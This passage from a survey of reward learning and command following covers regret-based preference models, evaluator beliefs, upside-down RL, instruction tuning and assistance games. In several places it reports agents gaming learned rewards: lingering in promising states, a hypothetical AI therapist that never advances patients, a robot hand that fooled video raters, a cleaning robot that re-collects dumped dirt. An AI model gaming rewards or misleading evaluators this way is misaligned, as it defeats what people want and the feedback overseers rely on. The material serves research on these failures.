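| Best total available at the end | −8 + 50 = 42 | −2 + 50 = 48 |
| Regret, given a best total of 45 at the start | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
| Probability of being preferred under partial return | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability of being preferred under regret | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If a person chooses clip B and passes up two coins, a learner that assumes partial return may conclude that coins are bad, or that the squares on the way to the destination are rewarding in themselves.

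When luck plays a part, partial return and regret can measure different things. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, partial return reflects that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret reflects that buying the ticket was a poor decision. A third model, *change in expected return*, scores a clip by the rewards in it plus how much the van's prospects have improved. It equals negative regret when nothing is random, but unlike regret, it gives credit for good luck.

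According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the 2022 study found that regret predicted a set of human preferences better than partial return and produced learned rewards closer to the true reward. Partial return remains more common, partly because it is easier to compute. Regret requires the learner to re-estimate the best achievable total each time it revises its reward function. The choice matters less for most language models because their evaluators usually compare single answers, which are one-step decisions, and the two preference models are largely the same for such decisions.

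### Treating a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues examine what happens when people choose with the future in mind but the learner assumes they don't. For example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that treats her choice as evidence of immediate enjoyment will keep serving vegetables even if she dislikes them.

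They prove that a learner can mistake value for reward entirely. Suppose that both clips in a comparison show a single step from the same state, and that people judge each clip by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. The starting state's reward cancels because it is the same in both clips, so only the values of the end states affect the choice. A learner that assumes people judge by partial return attributes the whole difference to reward. With unlimited data of this kind, and comparisons that link all the states, the reward function it learns equals the true *value* function plus a constant.

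Rewarding a machine for reaching places that people consider promising can turn out badly, as a three-state example shows. The machine starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.01. It then enters a preparatory state with a reward of -1 per step. It can stay there for any number of steps or move on to the goal, which has a reward of 100, and then return to waiting.

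The best policy is to keep moving round, which earns 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except in the preparatory state, where it is 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, moving round earns 1.03 per step and staying in the preparatory state earns 5, so the machine stays there. Under the true reward, it then loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result. Any learned reward above 0.99 for the preparatory state would cause this, and 0.99 is less than a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

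The example has two features that Marklund and colleagues consider dangerous in general. The machine can't reach the goal often, and it can easily linger in a promising but unrewarding state. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only this example, and they say their formal definition is probably too strict for real cases. But they point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

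They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually for longer. A system trained on their transcripts might learn a reward for each one-minute success. Since a cured patient provides no more of these successes, the system could get the most reward by never moving on to longer periods.

One remedy, which Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024, is to fit two functions to people's choices, one for reward and another for the value they expect from the state where a clip ends. Another remedy is to learn the advantage under the best possible policy. This advantage is never positive, because no action beats the best one, so a machine can't gain reward by circling. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that using this advantage as a reward leaves the best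 policies unchanged. But in their experiments, machines that maximised an approximation of it did poorly.

### What evaluators believe about the machine

The regret model also assumes that evaluators expect perfect behaviour once the clip is over. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If an evaluator prefers it for that reason but the trained car steers imprecisely, the car may drive off the cliff. The researchers therefore propose replacing the best policy in the regret model with the policy the evaluator *believes* the machine will follow.

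They tested the effect of wrong beliefs in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the machine acted randomly with a fixed probability and simulated evaluators each assumed a value for that probability. When the machine never acted randomly, evaluators who knew this produced a policy with an average return of 7.92, while those who expected some random actions produced policies with average returns between 1.71 and 3.49. When it acted randomly half the time, the average return was −8.45 with evaluators who expected no random actions and −7.36 with those who knew the true probability. But when it acted randomly 10% of the time, evaluators who expected no random actions did better (3.11) than those with accurate beliefs (1.47).

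Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others watched no introductory video. Each pair showed one faster car and one more cautious car, both driving legally. People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no introductory video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers they gave with extremely high confidence. The researchers recommend showing evaluators typical examples of what the machine currently does, and warn that selected examples could manipulate them.

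An evaluator can also be wrong about what the machine has done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to hold the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and evaluators rewarded it. Their feedback made sense given what they thought they saw. If the learner had an accurate model of their beliefs, it could interpret the reward as approval of grasping.

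Lang and Forré treat a rating as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present. In one example, a child called Alice rates stories that contain different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives a rating of 1 to a story with 1 unit of non-linear storytelling and 1 of moral lessons, and a rating of 4 to a story with 3 units of non-linear storytelling and 2 of moral lessons. If the weights of these features are n and m, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1, which means Alice likes non-linear storytelling and dislikes moral lessons. Her ratings of two more stories, −3 and 0, show that she dislikes rule-breaking (−2) and likes being scared (1).

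The method fails when evaluators never notice a feature. Suppose someone rates four pieces of code and misses the only security flaw in them. The ratings fit any weight for security flaws, including a positive one that would reward the machine for creating them. If the evaluator also rates a fifth piece and notices a security flaw in it, the ratings determine the weight, even though the evaluator still misses the earlier flaw. But the calculation works only if the learner knows what the evaluator noticed in each piece. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent such beliefs, but have not tested the idea.

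### Changing the people instead of the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose as the human model assumes, rather than fitting the model to people as all these proposals do. Their participants first learned the delivery game and its scoring, then compared pairs of clips. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could check each choice against partial return or regret.

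They tried three interventions. In the first, they showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. A designer couldn't do this in practice, because it requires already knowing the reward, but it shows how far people can be influenced. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with practice and corrections. In the third, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

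The table gives the share of choices that matched the target model, with and without each intervention.

| Intervention | Target model | People (with / without) | Match without | Match with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the model | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
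| Teaching the model | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching it, then changing the game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teaching it, then changing the game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
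| Changing the question, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the quantity and teaching the model each had significant effects for both targets, while changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In the game with chance, where tunnels took the van to random places, neither new question significantly improved the match with its own target. The question meant to target change in expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead made people's choices significantly more probable under the regret model.

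Without any intervention, people's choices matched regret better than partial return in all four experiments where outcomes didn't depend on chance. This supports the earlier finding that regret is closer to how people naturally choose. It also left less room for improvement from training people to use regret.

That may be part of the reason why training in regret didn't carry over to a new game. After learning the method with the van, people moved on to a spaceship game with different points, and their choices matched regret no better than those of untrained people. Training in partial return did carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On scales from 1 to 7, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 and their skill at the calculation at 4.6. Those trained in partial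 return gave ratings of 1.2 and 6.0. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

A better match did not always produce a better reward function. When people learned partial return and stayed with the van game, the rewards inferred from their choices led to good driving less often than those inferred from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a single reward function with the partial-return model. But in the spaceship game, training in regret improved the learned rewards even though it had not improved the match.

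Except for the displays, these experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests are based on several hundred individual choices, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

In the van game, people who had learned the regret rule also rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, while those who had learned the partial return rule rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2. Everyone in the study was playing for the same known points, so the researchers could tell when an answer followed the taught rule but went against the goal. A designer could not check this with real evaluators, whose goals nobody has written down.

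## Learning to follow commands by supervised learning

People who could not write down a reward function still routinely give each other commands. Command-conditioned supervised learning makes use of this by training a policy on pairs of commands and behaviours. The policy learns to reproduce the behaviour that goes with each command, without anyone having to infer a reward from what a person did.

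### The case for learning a policy directly

A robot that brings tea whenever its owner asks for it doesn't need to know why the owner wants tea or how often the owner makes mistakes when making it. The owner has stated the goal, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from imperfect behaviour. The owner also stays in control of the goal and can change it by asking for something else, such as coffee.

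Another argument is that mistaking a human goal for an error does more harm than mistaking an error for a goal. IRL can make the more harmful mistake because it has to divide human behaviour into goals and errors. For example, if a machine took a mother's real goal to be passing on her genes, it would regard her devotion to a disabled child as bad planning, and might "help" by moving resources away from the child. A machine that treats every human error as something people want would repeat those errors, which makes it limited but no stranger than a person.

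The usual objection to learning only from demonstrations is that a machine can't outdo its teachers unless it can detect their mistakes. A designer could instead use supervised learning to predict how people would judge results, but those predictions would again be a reward function.

Eric Jang's blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* argues that neural networks generalise best after training on large and varied datasets, and that supervised learning absorbs such data far more efficiently than reinforcement learning. Every supervised example shows the right output, whereas a reinforcement learner has to estimate from repeated attempts whether a change to its policy helped. Measuring a robot's success rate on one task to within a couple of percentage points can take thousands of trials. Jang therefore suggests training one network on the behaviour of many policies, good and bad, with a description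 of each as an input, and then giving it the description of a good policy. He cites AlphaStar, a system for playing the video game StarCraft, which performed better when trained to imitate players of all levels, with the level as an input, than when trained to imitate only experts.

Paul Christiano defends a related idea in *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on the website Arbital. His machine would not obey commands but would take whichever action its overseer would most approve of. Critics had objected that goals are easier to learn than policies, because data about what people want is plentiful and feedback on individual decisions is hard to get. Christiano replies that a machine seeking approval can still use IRL. Someone who had to please an alien overseer could watch the aliens, infer what they value and help them get it, and would need only a little feedback to confirm that the overseer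 approved. Unlike a machine built purely on IRL, this one would treat the inferred goal as an approximation and depart from it if it predicted that the overseer would object.

Christiano calls the two approaches complements and doesn't claim that a machine can do without goal inference. In his scheme, the machine has to learn the human model that the designer would otherwise supply. The pure version of the position, in which neither the designer nor the machine models the person, relies on methods that train on commands.

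### Upside-down reinforcement learning

In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow commands without anyone labelling its data. Many reinforcement learning methods take an action as input and predict the *return*, the total reward that will follow. Upside-down reinforcement learning instead takes the desired return as input and outputs an action. A command consists of two numbers, the return to achieve and the number of steps in which to achieve it.

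The training data come from *hindsight relabelling*, which treats whatever the machine achieved as though someone had ordered it. Suppose a robot earns 2 points for serving tea and 1 for washing a cup:

| Step | Action | Reward | Command attached in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fill the kettle | 0 | 3 points in 4 steps |
| 2 | Brew the tea | 0 | 3 points in 3 steps |
| 3 | Serve the tea | 2 | 3 points in 2 steps |
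| 4 | Wash the cup | 1 | 1 point in 1 step |

The robot may have been trying for 10 points, or acting at random. Either way, the episode is a genuine example of how to earn 3 points in four steps. Learning then goes as follows:

1. The robot acts at random for a few episodes and stores them.
2. It picks a random step from a stored episode, and counts the reward and the steps from there to the end.
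3. A neural network receives the state and this command, and gives each action a probability. Training reduces the loss, −log(probability of the action the robot took).
4. The robot sets itself a new command based on its best episodes, acts on it and stores the result. It keeps only the episodes with the highest returns.
5. It repeats the process from step 2.

If the network gives "fill the kettle" a probability of 0.25 at step 1, the loss is 1.39, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. With enough data, the network's output approaches a simple fraction:

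P(action | state, command) = matching records that begin with this action / all matching records

A matching record is one that starts in this state and achieves the commanded return in the commanded time.

The loss does not favour high returns. It trains the network to earn 3 points on command just as it trains it to earn 11. Improvement comes from the choice of which episodes to keep and what to command next. To set that command, the robot takes a fixed number of its best episodes, uses their average length as the time limit, and draws the desired return at random between their mean return and one standard deviation above it. If those episodes returned 7, 11, 11 and 11, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation 1.7, so the desired return is between 10 and 11.7, which can be more than the robot has ever achieved. While acting, the robot subtracts what it has earned from the desired return.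 After it earns 2 of 11 points, the command becomes 9 points in the time remaining.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the upside-down method with standard algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. It clearly beat both of the other algorithms in a dodging game. In a lunar landing task, it matched one and did worse than the other. At swimming, it beat two of three algorithms and equalled the third, but it learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly, and some runs failed. When the researchers withheld all rewards until the end of each episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, learned very slowly or failed completely, while the upside-down method kept much of its performance. For one trained lander, the correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98.

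Networks gave very inconsistent results when they received the command as extra input alongside the state. Training was more reliable when the command multiplied other signals inside the network, which made the output depend more strongly on the command. Some trained agents failed to produce a very low score when commanded to, because the robot discards its worse episodes.

All the scores in these tests came from reward functions that somebody had already written. If the reward function is flawed, a robot ordered to get "10 points" can get them without doing what people want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dirt can dump the dirt and collect it again. Commands have to take another form when nobody can score the goal.

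### Commands in words

A command can be a sentence instead of a desired return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a shift from systems that translated an instruction into a formal language to networks that take in the instruction and the scene together and output an action. At the time of the survey, most researchers used sentences built from templates, partly because reinforcement learning needed more data than they could collect with human-written instructions.

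Language-conditioned imitation avoids the trial and error by training on recordings of behaviour, each paired with a sentence. The loss is the same as before, except that words replace the two numbers. Relabelling also works here. *Just Ask for Generalization* describes a project that took arbitrary stretches of recorded behaviour, paired them with descriptions written afterwards, and trained a policy to reproduce the behaviour from the description.

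A description of behaviour leaves out more than a score does. If a robot carries a cup across the rug to the sink, "take the cup to the sink", "clear the table" and "cross the rug" may all describe what it did. The person who labels the movement chooses which of these commands the robot learns to associate with it. The method therefore assumes that people describe behaviour afterwards the way they would ask for it beforehand.

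*Instruction tuning* applies this kind of training to language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At this stage it may answer a question with further questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, with the loss

−Σ log P(next word of the response | instruction, response so far)

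The model learns to respond to an instruction in the way similar instructions were answered in the training data. If those answers contain confident mistakes, training encourages the model to repeat them. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, dates the spread of such curated training to 2023 and 2024, when laboratories increasingly trained models on web text and then on high-quality conversations and code.

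### What a command follower assumes

These methods work only if the following assumptions roughly hold:

- The command describes what the person wants. An order for points is only as good as the points, and an order in words may leave out something the person cares about.
- The behaviour paired with a command fulfils it. If demonstrators carry out "lay the table" badly, so will the policy.
- The behaviour produced the outcome. A good result that came from luck is a misleading example.
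- Later commands resemble the ones used in training. A network that has seen returns of up to 11 has no evidence about what to do when someone asks for 50.

### When the outcome was luck

Action A pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Action B always pays 5. A robot tries each of them 1,000 times and relabels the results. About 100 records show a return of 10, and every one of them came from A, so

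P(A | return 10) = 1

Given the command "return 10", the robot therefore chooses A, whose average payoff is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Given "return 5", it chooses B and gets 5 every time. The higher command produces a lower average return, and more data can't correct this, because every new record of 10 will also come from A.

In a sense, the robot has obeyed, since A is the only action that can return 10. The command was wrong for a person who wanted a high average. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which the policy fails even at the command itself. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them sometimes pays 1. The recorded behaviour chose all three equally often, and a third of the records that ended in 1 came from that gamble. On the command "return 1", the policy gambles a third of the time. The gamble averages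 −2.5, so the policy averages

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

even though a guaranteed 1 was available.

They prove that with unlimited data, a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how chance events in it turned out. "Return 10" fails this test, because a return of 10 reveals that A paid off.

Their fix, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups and relabels each episode with its group's average return. One network does the sorting, while another tries to predict what happens next in each episode. Training pushes the first network to form groups that don't help the second one predict, so that the groups reflect the machine's behaviour rather than chance. In the example above, every record of A would get the label 1 and every record of B the label 5. Asking for the highest available return,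 5, would then select B.

The table gives the best performance Paster and colleagues obtained with any command they tried, where 1 is the highest possible average. The last column shows results for CQL, a standard method that learns the value of each action. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Task | Trained on actual returns | Trained on group averages (ESPER) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
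| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

ESPER gives up some of the original simplicity, since estimating an average return is much the same job as estimating a value.

How much luck matters depends on how random the world is. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that upside-down reinforcement learning finds optimal policies when an action in a given situation always has the same result. They also prove that it behaves near-optimally when results are very nearly certain, though for infinitely many rounds of the basic algorithm the proof covers only two special cases. In more random worlds, a tiny change in the probabilities of results can abruptly change how often the policy reaches its goals. The proofs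 assume a finite world and ignore errors from limited data and neural networks.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that an agent in a mildly random world can often recover from bad luck by reacting to what happened. That may explain some of their good results, but Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests are nearly deterministic. Conversations and traffic are much less predictable, so success on those tests is weak evidence of how well a machine would follow people's commands.

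### When commands share the same experience

A policy can also get worse because it pools the experience it gathered under different commands. Suppose a robot can use either of two drinks machines. The left one makes coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time. The right one makes tea 60% of the time and otherwise makes nothing drinkable. The robot receives orders for tea and coffee equally often, and it already follows the best policy, using the left machine for coffee and the right one for tea.

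The robot now relabels each attempt with the drink it produced. Half of its attempts used each machine, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all attempts produced tea from the left machine and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% produced tea from the right. The left machine therefore accounts for 40% of the records labelled "tea". The retrained robot uses that machine for 40% of tea orders, and its success rate with tea drops from 60% to 52%. If it gathers new data and retrains, the rate falls to 48%, then to 45%, and eventually approaches 40%, the rate when the robot always uses the left machine, which is the wrong one for tea.

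Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain this by splitting the method into two steps. Relabelling first averages the robot's behaviour over all commands, and then favours the actions that tend to achieve the command in question:

new P(action | command) ∝ chance that the action achieves the command × average P(action) over all commands

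The second step always improves the policy, but the first step, averaging, can worsen it by more. The new policy can therefore provably be worse than the old one, and repeating the procedure can make it steadily worse. Averaging does the most damage when different commands call for different actions in the same situations, and none when the commands lead the robot to entirely different places. If only one command matters, the robot can avoid averaging by gathering all its data under that command. For example, a robot that only ever received orders for tea would keep using the right machine.

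For several commands, they propose dividing out the average. The robot learns a second policy that ignores the command and imitates its overall behaviour, and then chooses actions with

P(action | command) ∝ old P(action | command) × relabelled P(action | command) / average P(action)

For a tea order, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for the right machine and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the left. The old policy never used the left machine for tea, so the robot stays with the right one. The proof that this repair converges also requires discarding experience gathered under commands that call for very different behaviour, which the researchers did not do in their main experiments.

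The correction made almost no difference on five standard goal-reaching tasks, with a median improvement of 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues altered the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62% when they made some goals more common. Real commands are probably closer to the altered tasks, because people ask for some things far more often than others.

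### Adding reinforcement learning

Imitation limits a robot to its teachers' level of skill. It also lets errors build up, as *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes. A small error takes the robot into a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes more errors. Developers of the leading robot systems therefore now combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and a spoken or written order into movement, describes pretraining on robot demonstrations, web data, human video and simulations. Developers then adapt the model to a particular robot or task, using methods that range from further fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on experience from deployment.

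A method from the US start-up Physical Intelligence stays close to supervised learning. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and let the robot practise. Each attempt gets a label for its outcome, and an expert can step in to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict from the images and the command how far the robot is from success. The method uses changes in this prediction to estimate each action's advantage over the robot's usual behaviour, then reduces the estimate to a yes-or-no label. The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the command and this label as inputs. Setting the label to "yes" when the robot runs can then produce better behaviour.

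This kind of label also reduces the damage from luck. If a policy tries A and B equally often, its average return is 3, so every return of 5 or 10 counts as better than usual. In 1,000 tries of each action, the label applies to all 1,000 tries of B and about 100 tries of A. A policy given the command "better than usual" would therefore choose A only about 9% of the time and average about 4.6, compared with 1 for the command "return 10".

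Amin and colleagues report that practice more than doubled the robot's throughput on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without stopping. These are the company's own results. The method also relies on a reward based on whether each attempt succeeded and how long it took, so the spoken or written command no longer specifies the whole goal.

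Other developers combine the two differently. *GigaBrain-0.5M* proposes conditioning the policy on predictions of future states as well as value. *BEE* (2026) keeps the pretrained model fixed and uses human corrections to train a small policy that adjusts the model's actions.

Physical Intelligence went back to descriptions for its next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the training prompts describe the speed and quality of each recording as well as the task, so the model can still learn from slow or failed attempts. The company says this single model does as well at laundry, espresso and box building as its earlier specialist models, which it had tuned with reinforcement learning.

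The same model shows how hard it is to tell whether a command is new. It failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer when given only the overall task, but succeeded with step-by-step instructions. The company had found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. But The Decoder noticed that the public recordings show a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task.

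Language models went through a similar change earlier. Vedder, who also worked on π0.7, gives a deliberately simplified history in which developers first trained models to imitate web text, then curated the examples, and finally added reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. He expects robots to follow the same path, with much of their reinforcement learning done in simulation.

### When the commands are poor

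All these systems treat the order as a good guide to what the person wants. Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) dropped that assumption in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They used MiniRTS, a simplified strategy game in which one person gives orders such as "attack" or "build an archer" and another moves the units. The dataset contains 63,285 orders. The human pairs won only 47.2% of their games, against opponents weaker than the game's default, so both the orders and the moves were often bad. In one example, the commander orders a retreat when hardly any enemies are left. The researchers wanted a policy that would retreat but otherwise play as well as the order allowed.

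The method, RED, alternates between two kinds of training. In one phase, the policy plays without orders and uses reinforcement learning to win. In the other, it imitates the human games, which include orders, and its own victories. Neither phase rewards the policy for winning when it has been given an order. Using one network for both phases is meant to carry skill from games without orders over to games with them.

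The researchers compared RED with four alternatives. "RL only" starts from imitation and then trains purely to win. "IRL" adds a reward inferred from the human games. "Switch" imitates people when there is an order and otherwise uses the RL policy. "Joint" trains on winning and imitation at the same time. The table shows the percentage of games each policy won in 1,200 test games, repeated with three random seeds.

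| Orders given | RL only | IRL | Switch | Joint | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert orders from a script | 89.3 | 57.3 | 78.7 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| None | 57.5 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
| Random | 53.3 | 47.9 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| Imitations of human orders | 43.6 | 48.9 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Deliberately bad orders | 15.9 | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

RED won more often than Switch under both expert and random orders, which suggests that some skill carried over. It did only slightly better than Joint under expert orders, and slightly worse under random ones. The researchers wanted the near-total defeats under deliberately bad orders, because an obedient player should lose when its commander is trying to lose.

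Win rates are an indirect measure of obedience, however. Xu and colleagues classify the RL-only policy as ignoring commands, but expert orders raised its win rate from 57.5% to 89.3%. In a more direct test, they ordered each policy to build a particular unit at the start of a game. RED succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the unit, and the RL-only policy succeeded 82% to 99% of the time. The IRL policy almost never built three of the six units when ordered to.

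RED was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced half the words in the expert orders with random ones, its win rate fell from 92.6% to 56.7%, about the same as with no orders.

Finally, 30 student volunteers played with four of the policies and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 by how well they followed orders. The average ranks were 2.3 for RED, 2.4 for Switch, 2.5 for Joint and 2.8 for RL only. All four received almost the same number of first places, possibly because people favoured whichever policy they tried first. With these human commanders, RED won clearly more games than Switch or Joint. The RL only policy won about as many as RED, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to ignore orders and play to win.

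## Treating commands as evidence in a cooperative game

Most commands only partly describe what the person wants. Someone who says "pass me the red one" chose those words for a particular listener in a particular kitchen, and expects the listener to work out the rest. A command follower treats the command as a full description anyway. Another family of methods instead treats it as behaviour to explain, just like a demonstration. The machine works out which goals would have led a person to give this command in this situation, and acts on those.

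### A written reward as evidence

A reward function is the most precise command a person can give a machine, but even it can leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward that works for dirt paths and lawns, but never thinks about lava. When the robot later comes across lava, the reward gives it no reason to go round.

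Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as a choice she made with those paths and lawns in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(beta × average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training world)

The Boltzmann rule applies here too. The options are all the rewards Alice could have written, and the value of each is how well the robot would have done with it in the world she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

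Suppose Alice can write either "avoid grass" or "avoid dirt", and the robot obeys. The route she wants is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and beta is 2. The robot starts with even odds on which surface she dislikes and on whether lava is deadly.

| True reward | Probability of writing "avoid grass" | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grass, lava harmless | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
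| Dislikes grass, lava deadly | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Dislikes dirt, lava harmless | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Dislikes dirt, lava deadly | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The robot is now 88% sure that Alice dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about lava, because a penalty for lava would have made no difference in a world without any. A robot that took the reward literally would treat the missing penalty as proof that lava is harmless.

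The robot also has to use its uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a shortcut across the lava is worth 1 if lava is harmless and −10 if it is deadly, while the detour is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that lava is deadly, the shortcut is worth 0.45 on average, so a robot that maximises the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible rewards and choose the path that does best under the worst of them, so it takes the detour.

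In the simulations, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. Robots that used inverse reward design ended up in the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

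A robot this cautious will avoid everything missing from the training world, even an unexpected pot of gold. It also needs to know which world Alice had in mind, and the formula assumes that her mistakes are random.

### One reward, two players

Alice wrote her reward for the robot to use. Ordinary IRL does not model this kind of communication, because it assumes people act as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a framework that includes it, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*.

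A person and a robot act in the same world. At the start, chance selects a situation and a goal, θ, with probabilities that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward:

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

The person and the robot both want the highest expected discounted total of the person's reward, so if the robot learns that its owner wants coffee, it makes coffee for the owner. A solution to the game is a pair of strategies, one for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the best pair, the robot needs to track only the current state and the probability of each goal. Finding that pair is still very hard when there are many goals.

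In such a game, the person often does better by teaching than by doing the task well. In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

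Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that takes this choice at face value concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It estimates 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 at the start, but the robot would then have made 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

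For any θ below 0.5, making two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ), while making one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry below about 0.55. A person who only cared about her own two items would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So a robot that assumes people demonstrate like experts gives them a reason to demonstrate differently.

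Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated grid, using 500 random rewards. In one example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator also visited the second-best area. It chose the path that maximised

reward of the path − η × (difference between the path's features and those the true reward would produce on average)²

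where η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up in order to teach. Robots learned better from instructive demonstrations on all three of the researchers' measures. They did best when they assumed a moderate beta, because under a very high one many rewards predict the same path and the demonstrator can't show which one is right. The demonstrators were algorithms that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment shows how useful teaching can be, not how well people do it.

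In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell applied the same point to language. He said that ordinary IRL lets you show the system how you would like it to talk, but not describe your goals to it in words. A sentence can communicate a goal only if the speaker chose it for its effect on the listener.

### Literal and pedagogic speakers

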